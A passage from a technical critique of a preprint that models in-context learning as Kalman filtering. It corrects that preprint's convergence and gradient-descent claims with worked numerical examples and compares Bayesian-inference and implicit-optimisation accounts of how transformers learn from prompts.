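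The second step applies this to each window in turn, so the precision grows linearly. It also includes the claim that linear growth "translates into exponential decay" of the covariance. This is wrong, because the covariance is the inverse of the precision, so it falls like $1/t$ when the precision grows like $t$.

### The rate for a fixed task

Take a single hidden number that never moves, with $H = R = 1$. Each reading adds 1 to the precision, so

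$$P_t = \frac{1}{1/P_0 + t}.$$

From a prior variance of 4, this gives a posterior variance of 0.80 after one reading, 0.098 after ten and 0.010 after a hundred. Under exponential decay, every reading would remove at least a fixed fraction of the remaining variance, but here the second reading removes 44% of it and the hundred-and-first removes 1%. The example satisfies all the assumptions of Theorem 2, so the theorem is false as stated.

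The slower rate is standard. In *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter*, Ollivier (2017) writes that the covariance of a filter for a fixed parameter falls like $1/t$. The preprint's logarithmic bound on the total squared prediction error also fits that rate, since exponentially shrinking errors would have a finite sum.

The filter's uncertainty can still fall quickly at first. With a prior variance of 1,000, the first reading reduces the variance to 0.999, and the second only halves it. The first drop is so large because the prior is broad. After that, the filter needs four times as many readings to halve its standard deviation. This is compatible with useful learning from a few examples, but it gives no reason to expect the rapid progress to continue.

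Kiruluta's claim that contraction precedes convergence of the mean is harder to defend. If the model and the prior are right, the estimate's expected squared error after $t$ readings is exactly $P_t$, so on average the two fall together. Part of the apparent lag comes from the units. Variance is a squared quantity, and an 80% fall in the variance is only a 55% fall in the standard deviation. In the earlier example with readings of 2, 3 and 1, the standard deviation was 0.89 after the first reading, and the next two readings moved the estimate by less than that, by 0.62 and then −0.38. If a filter's computed variance fell well before its typical error, the filter would be overconfident.

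The appendix's condition for full convergence is also too weak. The appendix assumes only that the summed information from the inputs is positive in every direction, and concludes from this that the precision goes to infinity. Suppose the inputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their squares sum to about 1.645, which is positive but finite, so with a prior variance of 4 the posterior variance never falls below about 0.53. Full convergence requires the information to grow without limit. A long prompt does not guarantee this if its later tokens reveal less and less about the task.

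### When the task moves

The first step of the proof assumes that the task stands still. If the state follows $x_k = a\,x_{k-1} + q_{k-1}$, the predict step changes the precision before each reading arrives. Without process noise and with $H = R = 1$, the recursion becomes

$$\frac{1}{P_k} = \frac{1}{a^2 P_{k-1}} + 1.$$

What happens next depends on $a$. These are the posterior variances from a prior variance of 4, with a random walk ($Q = 1$) for comparison:

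| Dynamics | After 1 reading | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.5$, $Q = 0$ | 0.500 | 0.111 | 0.027 | 0.0000016 | 0 |
| $a = 1$, $Q = 0$ | 0.800 | 0.444 | 0.308 | 0.098 | 0 |
| $a = 2$, $Q = 0$ | 0.941 | 0.790 | 0.760 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| $a = 1$, $Q = 1$ | 0.833 | 0.647 | 0.622 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

The decay is exponential only in the first row, where it comes from the state's own dynamics rather than from the data. A state that halves at every step loses three quarters of its variance each time, even without any measurements. In Kiruluta's model, where the effective weights are $\theta_0 + Bx_t$, the filter's uncertainty about the task shrinks because such a state fades to zero and the model reverts to its original weights.

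If $|a|$ exceeds 1, the dynamics amplify old errors as fast as new readings reduce them. Setting $P_k = P_{k-1}$ in the recursion gives the limit $(a^2 - 1)/a^2$, which is 3/4 for $a = 2$.

In *Degenerate Kalman filter error covariances and their convergence onto the unstable subspace*, Bocquet, Gurumoorthy and colleagues (2016) prove the matrix version of these results for filters without process noise, a case that arises in weather forecasting. In directions that the dynamics shrink, the variance falls exponentially, at a rate set by the dynamics. In directions that neither grow nor shrink, it falls like $1/k$ if the observations keep supplying information at a steady rate. In growing directions, it settles at a positive level. They too write of covariance "collapse", but they mean that uncertainty becomes confined to the growing and neutral directions, where it can persist.

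Process noise sets a lower bound on the variance for any value of $a$. Bocquet and colleagues show that the variance before each update is never less than $Q$, because the predict step has just added that much. Kiruluta's Theorem 2 allows process noise but states that the covariance shrinks exponentially to zero, which conflicts with the steady level in the paper's appendix.

Theorem 1, which gives an upper bound on the covariance, is better supported. Once a full window of informative tokens has arrived, the covariance does have an upper bound that does not depend on the prior. This bound depends on the information in the most recent window and the noise added since.

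### What does fall exponentially

Classical filtering theory does contain an exponential result, but it concerns the starting estimate. Run two filters on the same readings with the same covariance, and start one estimate at 0 and the other at 10. The readings cancel from the difference between them, which evolves as

$$d_k = (1 - K_k H)\,a\,d_{k-1}.$$

For the random walk with $Q = R = 1$, the steady gain is 0.618, so each reading multiplies the difference between the filters' estimates by 0.382. After five readings, the initial difference of 10 has shrunk to 0.08, so the starting estimates have almost no effect. Each filter's variance stays at 0.618 throughout, so its uncertainty does not decrease.

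*Kalman Gradient Descent* (2018) restates the general theorem from Andrew Jazwinski's textbook on filtering. The theorem requires uniform observability and uniform complete controllability. The second condition means that process noise disturbs every direction of the state. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) uses the same theory to bound the effect of an initial error by an exponentially shrinking factor. Kiruluta assumes observability but not controllability.

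The missing condition matters because observability and controllability, which together classically guarantee exponential forgetting, also prevent the covariance from collapsing to zero. Under both conditions, *Ellipsoidal constrained state estimation in presence of bounded disturbances* (2020) gives an upper bound and a positive lower bound on the covariance.

A filter without process noise can still be stable, but its starting estimate may lose influence more slowly. *On Stability of the Kalman Filter for Discrete Time Output Error Systems* proves that uniform observability is enough for stability in this case. For continuous time, *Stability of the Kalman filter for continuous time output error systems* distinguishes exponential from polynomial convergence. Convergence is polynomial for the fixed quantity. With a prior variance of 4, the starting estimate has a weight of $0.25/(0.25 +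 t)$ after $t$ readings, which is 2.4% after ten.

When the task does not change, a filter that allows for drift quickly reduces the influence of the starting estimate, but its variance does not approach zero. If the filter does not allow for drift, the variance and the influence of the starting estimate both fall like $1/t$.

The covariance can also approach its floor exponentially. *Duality for nonlinear filtering* (2022) describes a 1996 theorem by Ocone and Pardoux that shows this for a continuous-time filter with constant matrices. In the random-walk example, the distances from the floor after the first three readings are 0.215, 0.029 and 0.004, each about a seventh of the one before. A corrected Theorem 2 could therefore describe $P_t - P_\infty$, the distance from the floor, instead of $P_t$.

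Even that version needs constant matrices, and in a prompt $H_t$ changes with every token, so there is no single steady value to approach. According to *Asymptotic forecast uncertainty and the unstable subspace* (2017), the classical guarantees for changing matrices are that, again given observability and controllability, errors stay bounded and the filter's long-run behaviour does not depend on how it started.

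### The limit that gives gradient descent

Theorem 4 takes the measurement noise $R$ to zero with the covariance $P$ held fixed, and claims that the Kalman update becomes a gradient step of size $P$. The proof sketch finds the right limit for the gain,

$$K \to P H^{\mathsf T}(H P H^{\mathsf T})^{-1},$$

but this is not a gradient step. For a single number the limit is $1/H$, and $P$ has cancelled out. The filter trusts a noise-free reading completely and moves the estimate until it reproduces the reading exactly. With several components, it moves the estimate just far enough to satisfy the one equation that the reading supplies, which is a normalised projection.

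Gradient descent on the squared error $(y - Hm)^2/2R$ with step size $P$ would instead use a gain of $PH/R$. The exact Kalman gain is $PH/(H^2P + R)$, so the two agree when $R$ is much larger than $H^2P$. With $P = 4$ and $H = 2$:

| Measurement noise $R$ | Exact Kalman gain | Gradient-step gain $PH/R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | unbounded |
| 1 | 0.471 | 8.000 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.080 |
| 10,000 | 0.00080 | 0.00080 |

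Plain gradient descent approximates a Kalman filter in the opposite limit to the one in Kiruluta's theorem. The approximation holds when readings are very noisy, or when the estimate is already so precise that one more reading hardly matters. The two methods differ most when readings are noise-free.

Even without taking a limit, every Kalman update is a gradient step on the loss of the new observation, with the posterior covariance as the step size. Ollivier derives this from the identity $K_t R_t = P_t H_t^{\mathsf T}$, where $P_t$ is the covariance after the update. For the row with $R = 100$, the posterior variance is $1/(0.25 + 0.04) = 3.45$, and $3.45 \times 2/100$ gives the exact gain of 0.069.

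From this, Ollivier proves that an extended Kalman filter for a fixed parameter is identical at every step to online natural gradient descent with a learning rate of $1/(t+1)$. Natural gradient descent rescales each step by the inverse of the Fisher information, so the result does not depend on the units of the parameters. *The Extended Kalman Filter is a Natural Gradient Descent in Trajectory Space* (2019) extends the correspondence to states that change over time.

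The idea that gradient descent is a degenerate filter also predates the preprint. Ollivier cites a 1992 paper that made the claim about backpropagation. The exact result is more useful to the debate over in-context learning than the supposed limit, because it means that gradient-step and filtering accounts can describe the same calculation. They differ only if their step sizes change differently as evidence accumulates.

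### What the filter would measure

The proposed measurement is the change in loss between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the adapted weights $\theta_t$. A frozen model can't provide this measurement, because $\theta_t$ depends on the hidden state that the filter is meant to estimate. Without the measurement, the filter can't compute the innovation it needs to update the mean.

One could substitute the loss at the current estimate, $\theta_0 + Bm$. To first order, the measured change is then $Hm$, which is what the filter predicted, so the innovation is zero. The covariance would still shrink, because its equations don't contain the reading. In the earlier "maison" example, the variance of the French component would fall from 1 to 0.1 while its estimate stayed at 0, even though the reading provided no new information.

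Another possibility is to set the target loss to zero, as if the right adaptation made every token certain. This at least pushes the estimate towards lower loss, but it gives wrong answers whenever text is unpredictable. Suppose the state $x$ sets a token's probability through $p = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, and the estimate is already correct at $p = 0.9$. If the token appears, the loss is 0.105 and its slope is −0.1. If it doesn't, the loss is 2.303 and the slope is 0.9. When $R$ is large, the estimate moves in proportion to minus the slope times the loss, which is +0.01 in the first case and −2.07 in the second. The probability-weighted average is −0.20, so the filter drifts away from the correct value.

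Extended Kalman filters for classification avoid the problem by using the outcome itself as the measurement. In Ollivier's version, the innovation is 1 minus the predicted probability for the category that occurred, and 0 minus the predicted probability for every other category. In the example, the token's innovation is +0.1 when it appears and −0.9 when it doesn't, which averages to zero when the estimate is right. The noise covariance also comes from the predicted probabilities, and for a two-way choice it is $p(1 - p)$. Both can be computed from the text and the current estimate, since the next token is the label.

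Using this measurement would also let an outcome with many categories inform the filter about several directions of the state at once, whereas a token's loss adds precision along only one. The information that each token adds would become exactly the Fisher information of the prediction. In the two-way example this is $p(1 - p)$, or 0.25 at even odds and 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so a token that the model could already predict adds almost nothing.

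The preprint's Algorithm 1, which uses labelled pairs, also has a valid innovation. But Algorithm 1 and the classification filter are both procedures that someone would have to run on top of a language model. Both require an output from the adapted weights and that output's gradient with respect to the state, and an ordinary forward pass computes neither. Kiruluta distinguishes filtering from meta-learning by saying that filtering adapts without gradients, but the proposed $H_t$ is built from a gradient.

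### How a correct update can raise uncertainty

Even a well-defined covariance would differ from a model's loss and from its predictive entropy, which measures the spread of its distribution over the next outcome. Suppose an observer believes there is a 90% chance that a coin is biased to land heads 99% of the time and a 10% chance that it is fair. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.941, so the predictive entropy is 0.32 bits. If many tosses then show that the coin is fair, the observer's uncertainty about which coin it is falls from 0.47 bits to almost nothing, but the predictive entropy rises to 1 bit. The average loss per toss cannot fall below 1 bit, however well the observer knows the coin.

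A Kalman filter's forecasts can also widen because the input $H$ changes. The predictive variance is $H^2P + R$. With $P = 0.31$ and $R = 1$, this variance is 1.31 for an input of 1 and about 32 for an input of 10, although the uncertainty about the state, $P$, is the same in both cases.

Uncertainty about the task can rise as well. Suppose a reader of a prompt gives probability 0.9 to one task and 0.1 to another, and the next example is nine times as likely under the second. Bayes' rule multiplies 0.9 by 1 and 0.1 by 9, so the two tasks become equally likely and the entropy of the belief rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. This update is correct because the example was informative, and the reader had either been leaning towards the wrong task or met a misleading example.

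A linear-Gaussian measurement update cannot raise uncertainty, even when the reading is a surprise. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), a review of methods that combine forecasts with observations, explains that the covariance after an update is always smaller than or equal to the covariance before it. The predict step can raise the covariance, but by an amount that doesn't depend on whether the last reading was a surprise.

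For Bayesian learners in general, uncertainty is guaranteed to contract only on average. Suppose there are two tasks and two possible examples, and each example has probability 0.9 under one task and 0.1 under the other. If the learner currently assigns probability 0.9 to one task, its belief has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The example that favors that task has an 82% chance of appearing and would lower the entropy to 0.10 bits. The other example has an 18% chance and would raise it to 1 bit. The expected entropy after one example is therefore 0.26 bits.

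If a language model became less certain about its task after a contradictory example, that would be evidence against a Kalman filter with a fixed task, but not against Bayesian inference in general. A steady fall in uncertainty over a consistent prompt would be compatible with both.

### Linearisation and overconfidence

Gaussian beliefs are reasonable when the unknown is continuous and there is plenty of data. Ollivier cites the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which says that under mild conditions posterior distributions approach Gaussians as observations accumulate. A posterior over a list of distinct tasks, such as translating into French or into German, does not approach a Gaussian. Few-shot learning also has the least data, so the theorem does little to justify the Gaussian assumption in the case that matters most to the proposal.

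Linearisation is reasonable when the function is nearly straight across the range of states to which the filter still assigns substantial probability. For the same curve $p = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, with a prior of mean 0 and variance 4 for $x$, the slope is 0.25 at the mean and 0.105 one standard deviation away, so a single tangent is already a poor fit. After one success, an extended Kalman filter gives a mean of 1.00 and a variance of 2.00. The exact posterior, computed numerically, has a mean of 1.21 and a variance of 2.53, so the filter understates the variance by about a fifth.

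Engineers know this bias well. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) attributes it to the gain, which the filter computes as though it still minimised the posterior covariance even when its inputs are only approximate. In a sensor problem, *Estimation Procedures for Robust Sensor Control* (2013) found that a linearised filter's error terms drastically understated the true error as the initial uncertainty widened. This creates a tension within Kiruluta's account, which needs a broad prior to explain why the first few examples help so much, but a narrow one for the linear approximation to hold.

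More tokens may not correct the error, particularly if the filter keeps using the tangent at $\theta_0$. Kiruluta includes the tangent's approximation error in the noise term, but that error depends on the state, so it can bias every reading in the same direction. Suppose the true measurement is $x + 0.1x^2$ and the filter uses the tangent at zero, which is $x$. If the state is 2, the readings centre on 2.4. After a hundred readings with unit noise, the estimate is close to 2.4 and the stated standard deviation is 0.1, so the estimate is off by about four stated standard deviations. An extended filter that recomputes the slope at each new estimate reduces this error.

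Dependence between readings has a similar effect. If a single reading with noise variance 1 appears a hundred times, a filter that treats the copies as independent will compute a variance of 0.01, although the estimate's true squared error is still about 1. Text is full of repeated and overlapping evidence, and the proposal's noise model doesn't account for it.

Ignoring drift can cause even larger errors. Theorem 3's error bound has an extra term for process noise, which is unnecessary if the filter has the right $Q$, because $P_t$ already includes the drift. If $Q$ is wrongly set to 0, no fixed multiple of the process noise can bound the extra error. The estimate approaches the average of all the readings while the state drifts away from that average, and the expected squared error grows by about a third of the process noise variance per step. With drift of variance 0.01 per step and $R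 = 1$, the filter's calculated variance after a thousand readings is 0.001, while its expected squared error is about 3.3. With the right $Q$, the expected squared error would be 0.095.

Control engineers call this kind of failure filter divergence, which *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* describes as repeated underestimation of the real error. Once the stated variance is far smaller than the measurement noise, the gain is so low that observations that could correct the estimate have little effect on it. Whether the error stays bounded depends on the system and on the mistake. Costa and Astolfi, in *On the Stability of the Recursive Kalman Filter for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, derive testable conditions for a bounded error when a filter runs with the wrong noise values.

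A common remedy is to keep the covariance from collapsing. In weather and ocean models, practitioners enlarge it artificially, which is called inflation. Ollivier describes fading-memory filters, which divide the covariance by a number below one before each reading and so give less weight to old data. These filters reportedly often do better when the data do not follow the assumed model.

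## Two rival accounts: inference over known tasks, and implicit optimisation

The filtering proposal competes with two older accounts. In one, training exposes a language model to many tasks, and the prompt provides evidence about which one applies. In the other, the forward pass works as an optimiser that fits a small model to the prompt's examples. Researchers have tested both mainly on transformers they trained from scratch on synthetic data, where they can calculate the best possible answer to every prompt.

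### Inference over known tasks

In this account $\theta$ stands for a task, not for the model's weights. Suppose that every training sequence arises in two stages, a draw of a task from a distribution $p(\theta)$ and then a draw of tokens from that task. Averaging over the tasks gives the probability of the next token $y$:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\; d\theta.$$

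If the earlier examples tell us nothing more about $y$ once the task is known, the first factor reduces to $p(y \mid \theta)$, with the current question understood as given:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\; d\theta.$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution. Bayes' rule supplies the second factor.

Training pushes a model towards this formula even though nobody builds Bayes' rule into it. The training loss is the average negative log-probability of the next token, and the true conditional probabilities give the lowest average. When the data come from a mixture of tasks, those probabilities form the posterior predictive distribution. With squared error as the loss, the best forecast is the mean of that distribution. This argument concerns only the model's outputs, so a model could make the same predictions without computing a posterior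 over tasks.

Suppose half the training sequences follow $y = x$ plus noise and the other half follow $y = 3x$ plus noise, with noise variance 1. A prompt with the single example $x = 1$, $y = 2.5$ raises the probability of slope 3 from 0.5 to 0.73, and the best forecast for another input of 1 is 2.46. If slope 3 is correct and every input is 1, the log-odds in its favour grow by 2 per example on average, so after five examples the wrong slope typically has a probability of about 0.00005. This exponential contraction occurs because the candidate tasks are discrete, with gaps between them, and a filter for a fixed continuous quantity lacks it.

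Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked out the account for data closer to text in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and emits a token at each step. Each document has one "concept", which sets the probabilities of these changes. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer the concept from the document so far.

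A few-shot prompt looks odd to such a model. In a biography, a nationality tends to follow a name and an occupation tends to follow the nationality. A prompt that lists names and nationalities jumps from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", which is very unlikely under the training distribution. Xie and colleagues prove that inference can still succeed. Relative to the right concept $\theta^*$, a wrong concept $\theta$ has a likelihood of

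$$\exp\big(n\, r_n(\theta)\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If $r_n$ settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's influence vanishes exponentially. This happens when the tokens within an example separate the two concepts by more than the unnatural jumps between examples can obscure. The most likely answer then becomes the best possible one as $n$ grows. When some concepts are too similar to separate, longer examples still reduce the error.

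The theorem assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept belongs to the training family. To test real networks, Xie and colleagues built a dataset called GINC from five concepts, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but stayed flat when training included only one concept. In-context learning also failed on prompts from five new concepts. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025), which reuses GINC, also reports failure when the data do not match the topic.

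A theory that considers only the training distribution cannot explain some differences in the GINC results. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same validation loss, 1.33, but in-context accuracies of 81% and 85%. An LSTM, an older, recurrent type of network, reached 96% with a slightly worse loss of 1.35.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, extend the account to models that learn from finite data. Their tasks come in several types, such as linear regression, and each type contains a continuous range of functions. For squared error they use the identity

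$$\text{average error} = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}.$$

The Bayes gap is the average squared distance between the model's forecast and the posterior mean. For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, this gap has a proven upper bound that falls with more and longer training prompts. Even a perfect model still has error from the posterior variance. The part of that variance due to uncertainty about the type of task vanishes exponentially with the number of examples $t$, and the rest depends on how hard the true type is to learn. A few examples are therefore enough to identify a task as linear regression, but uncertainty about its coefficients falls more slowly, at a rate of $1/t$.

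The bound applies to the weights that minimise the loss on the training prompts, each of which uses a newly drawn function. Ordinary training may not find those weights, and a real training set may reuse the same tasks many times.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

The optimisation account makes a more specific claim about what the network computes. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives weights with which a single attention layer performs one gradient descent step on the prompt's examples. The construction leaves out the softmax, which normally turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to one. In the resulting linear attention, each example supplies a key and a value, and the token being updated supplies a query. The layer multiplies each value by the dot product of its key and the query, then adds up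 the results.

Let the prompt contain the examples $(x, y) = (1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, followed by the question $x = 3$. Fit a line $y = wx$, starting from $w = 0$, by reducing the loss $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (wx_i - y_i)^2$. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i.$$

With $N = 2$ and $\eta = 0.2$ this is $0.1 \times (2 + 8) = 1$, so the forecast for the question becomes 3.

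The attention layer reaches the same forecast without storing $w$. Its keys are the inputs 1 and 2, its values are the outputs 2 and 4, and its query is 3. Multiplying the query by each key gives 3 and 6. The sum of the values weighted by these products is $3 \times 2 + 6 \times 4 = 30$, and an output scale of $\eta/N = 0.1$ turns this into 3. The two calculations always agree because they multiply the same numbers in a different order: $\left(\sum_i y_i x_i\right)x_q = \sum_i y_i (x_i x_q)$, where $x_q$ is the query.

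The layer also subtracts the new line's forecasts, 1 and 2, from the examples' outputs, which leaves residuals of 1 and 2. A second layer with the same weights uses these residuals to add $0.1 \times (3 \times 1 + 6 \times 2) = 1.5$ to the forecast. This brings it to 4.5, the same forecast a second gradient step would give. Further layers bring it closer to the right answer, 6.

To test whether training produces such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks with ten-dimensional inputs and ten noiseless examples. Its loss matched that of one gradient step with the best learning rate, and both losses rose in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. After correction for an arbitrary scale factor, the trained weights closely resembled the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. Similar weights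 are stronger evidence about the mechanism than matching predictions alone. The result also agrees with theory, since *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves the claim in its title for one layer of linear attention.

The match is less direct in larger networks. Trained networks with two and five layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps. They behaved like a variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for uneven curvature. Matching five separate layers required tuning ten additional parameters. A single layer of ordinary softmax attention with one head could not match a gradient step, although two heads came closer.

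### A faster optimiser

Gradient descent is slow when some directions of the inputs vary much more than others. Second-order methods correct for this by using the curvature of the loss. One of them, iterative Newton, repeatedly improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^{\mathsf T}X$, where the rows of $X$ are the examples' inputs:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^{\mathsf T}y.$$

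In the example above, $S = 1 + 4 = 5$ and $X^{\mathsf T}y = 10$. Starting from $M = 0.1$ gives $w = 1$, the same as the first gradient step.

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2nd | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 3rd | 1.750 | 1.875 |
| 4th | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 5th | 1.938 | 1.99997 |

Each gradient step halves the distance to the correct slope, which is 2. Each Newton iteration squares the fraction of the error that remains, so the fraction goes from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. Each extra Newton iteration therefore doubles the total number of gradient steps needed to reach the same error.

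Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, looked for this difference inside a trained 12-layer transformer. They used the task from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), with 20 coefficients and noiseless outputs, and gave the model up to 40 examples. They froze the network and trained a separate readout on each layer's hidden states to recover the forecast available at that depth. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer advanced the forecast by about three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth.

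A further experiment used inputs whose variance was 100 times larger in half the directions than in the other half. Gradient descent now needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer matched 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the easier data. The transformer has 12 layers, so it cannot perform 2,000 successive gradient steps if each step takes a layer.

Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer with $k + 8$ layers can perform $k$ Newton iterations, but the proof uses a simplified form of attention. Their construction performs one iteration per layer, while the trained network advanced by about three iterations per layer, so it was probably not running that construction. BFGS, another second-order method, showed the same linear relationship with depth, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. They also mention a later finding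 that a variant of gradient descent can imitate iterative Newton, which makes the two versions of the account harder to distinguish.

Constructions now extend beyond linear regression to logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that transformers with linear attention can approximate second-order methods for this task. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but doesn't establish whether training produces them.

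### Why equal predictions do not identify an algorithm

Linear regression has one drawback as a test, which is that many algorithms end at the same answer. Take again the fixed quantity with prior mean 0, prior variance 4 and noise variance 1, and the readings 2, 3 and 1. Ridge regression, the posterior mean, recursive least squares and gradient descent on the ridge objective all give 1.85, but they take different routes:

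| Procedure | Estimates along the way | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression or posterior mean, in one calculation | none | 1.85 |
| Recursive least squares, one reading at a time | 1.60, 2.22 | 1.85 |
| Gradient descent on all three readings, step size 0.2 | 1.20, 1.62, 1.77, 1.82, … | 1.85 |

The ridge objective has a single minimum, so gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to it. The gradient descent estimates rise steadily because every step uses all the data. Recursive least squares overshoots after the second reading because it has not yet used the third, which is low.

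Even gradient descent without a penalty can produce the same number if it stops early. Two steps of size 0.241 on the three readings give 1.85. But the match depends on the amount of data. After the first reading alone, the posterior mean is 1.60, while two steps of the same size give only 0.85.

If a model's predictions match a known algorithm's over many prompts, the match identifies the function the model computes from prompts to answers, but not the steps it uses. A mismatch is more informative because it rules out every algorithm that computes the same function as the known one. The two accounts can both be right about the same model, because inference over tasks specifies which answer to give and optimisation is one way to find it. They conflict when the optimiser stops before it converges, or converges to something other than the posterior mean for the training tasks.

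### How noise and model size change the best match

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared trained transformers with several textbook methods on linear problems with eight coefficients. They concentrated on prompts with fewer than eight examples, where the methods disagree because many linear functions fit the data perfectly. On noiseless data, their 16-layer model closely matched ordinary least squares. Like least squares, it consistently used the fitting function with the smallest coefficients.

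They then added noise, and at every setting they tried, the ridge penalty that best fitted the transformer's answers was the Bayesian one, the noise variance divided by the prior variance. This is a demanding test of the inference account because the training data fix both variances in advance, leaving no free parameter to adjust.

Smaller models made different predictions. On noiseless data, a one-layer model was closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to ordinary least squares. Without noise, the best ridge penalty is zero, so the models closest to ridge regression were not making the Bayesian prediction. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that in-context learning does not always minimise the expected error, and that a model without the capacity to do so may still follow a recognisable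 algorithm.

Their theoretical results include a construction close to the Kalman filter. To solve ridge regression one example at a time, they use the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the inverse of a matrix $A$ after the addition of $xx^{\mathsf T}$:

$$(A + xx^{\mathsf T})^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}xx^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}}{1 + x^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}x}.$$

With $A^{-1}$ as the prior covariance and noise variance 1, this is the filter's covariance update for a fixed state. They prove that a transformer can perform one such update with a fixed number of layers and a hidden state whose size grows with $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of coefficients. A gradient step needs a hidden state whose size is proportional to $d$. In this construction, each additional example requires another group of layers, so their 16-layer model could not have used it to process 40 examples in turn.

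They also trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to recover intermediate quantities from the hidden states of a model for regression with four coefficients. The probes could recover the vector $X^{\mathsf T}y$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients from around layer 12. This order fits a calculation that first summarises the examples and then solves for the coefficients. But gradient descent, Newton's method and ridge regression all use $X^{\mathsf T}y$, so finding it does not favour any of them.

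### When the training tasks become numerous

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues reported results that directly conflict with the inference account. They trained transformers on a fixed list of $M$ regression tasks. Each task was a set of eight coefficients, drawn once from a Gaussian distribution and reused throughout training with new inputs and noise. Each prompt had up to 16 examples, with noise variance 0.25.

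For this training set, the Bayesian forecast is based on a weighted average of the $M$ listed tasks, with more weight on those that fit the prompt better. It has the lowest possible training loss but does badly on tasks outside the list. In the earlier example, the list contains only slopes 1 and 3. If the prompt has 100 examples from slope 2, all with input 1, the evidence for one listed slope over the other depends entirely on the noise and has a standard deviation of 20 in log-odds. The posterior therefore usually puts almost all its weight on one of the two wrong slopes, whereas ridge regression would estimate a slope close to 2.

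With up to about $2^6 = 64$ training tasks, the transformer closely matched the error of the Bayesian forecast for the list and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it began to do better than the forecast on new tasks and moved towards ridge regression. It did worse than the forecast on the training tasks, so it was not fully minimising its training loss.

Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of sequences per task. Up to a threshold between $2^{14}$ (16,384) and $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks, this taught the model its list more thoroughly. Above the threshold, more training on the same list instead made the model more like ridge regression. The threshold was in the same place whether they doubled the number of training steps or the batch size.

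The threshold rose only moderately with the size of the problem, to roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ training tasks for 8, 16 and 32 coefficients. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks densely grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, so the transformer generalised from far fewer tasks than that. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning.

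This is consistent with the theorem of Wakayama and Suzuki, in which each training prompt uses a newly drawn function rather than one from a reused list. It also agrees with the two modes Yan and colleagues found, one for known tasks and another that appears only after diverse training. A Kalman filter with a Gaussian prior could describe the transformers above the threshold, which behave like ridge regression, but not those trained on a short list, because their posterior has a separate peak for each task.

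### The reply that the model has a different prior

Ridge regression amounts to Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior, so a defender of the inference account can argue that the model above the threshold still follows Bayes' rule, but with a prior that is broader than the list of tasks it was trained on.

In the simplest version of this reply, the model stores its many tasks only approximately, so each point in the prior spreads into a small cloud. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each point with a Gaussian and choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. At moderate task diversity, the transformer still outperformed this smoothed forecast.

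A better version treats the list of training tasks as a sample. A statistician who saw thousands of coefficients in a bell-shaped pattern would infer the distribution behind them and expect new tasks to come from it. Another result supports this version. When the training tasks came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, transformers above the threshold learned the best estimator for that distribution rather than defaulting to ridge regression, apparently because they had picked up the shape of the task distribution.

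Accepting this reply still means dropping part of the original argument. Training was supposed to produce Bayesian behaviour because the posterior predictive for the training tasks has the lowest loss. Above the threshold, the model's loss is higher than this minimum, so something else about training must favour the broader prior. If theorists may also choose the prior after seeing the results, almost any behaviour can count as Bayesian. The noise experiments of Akyürek and colleagues avoid this problem because the prior was known beforehand.

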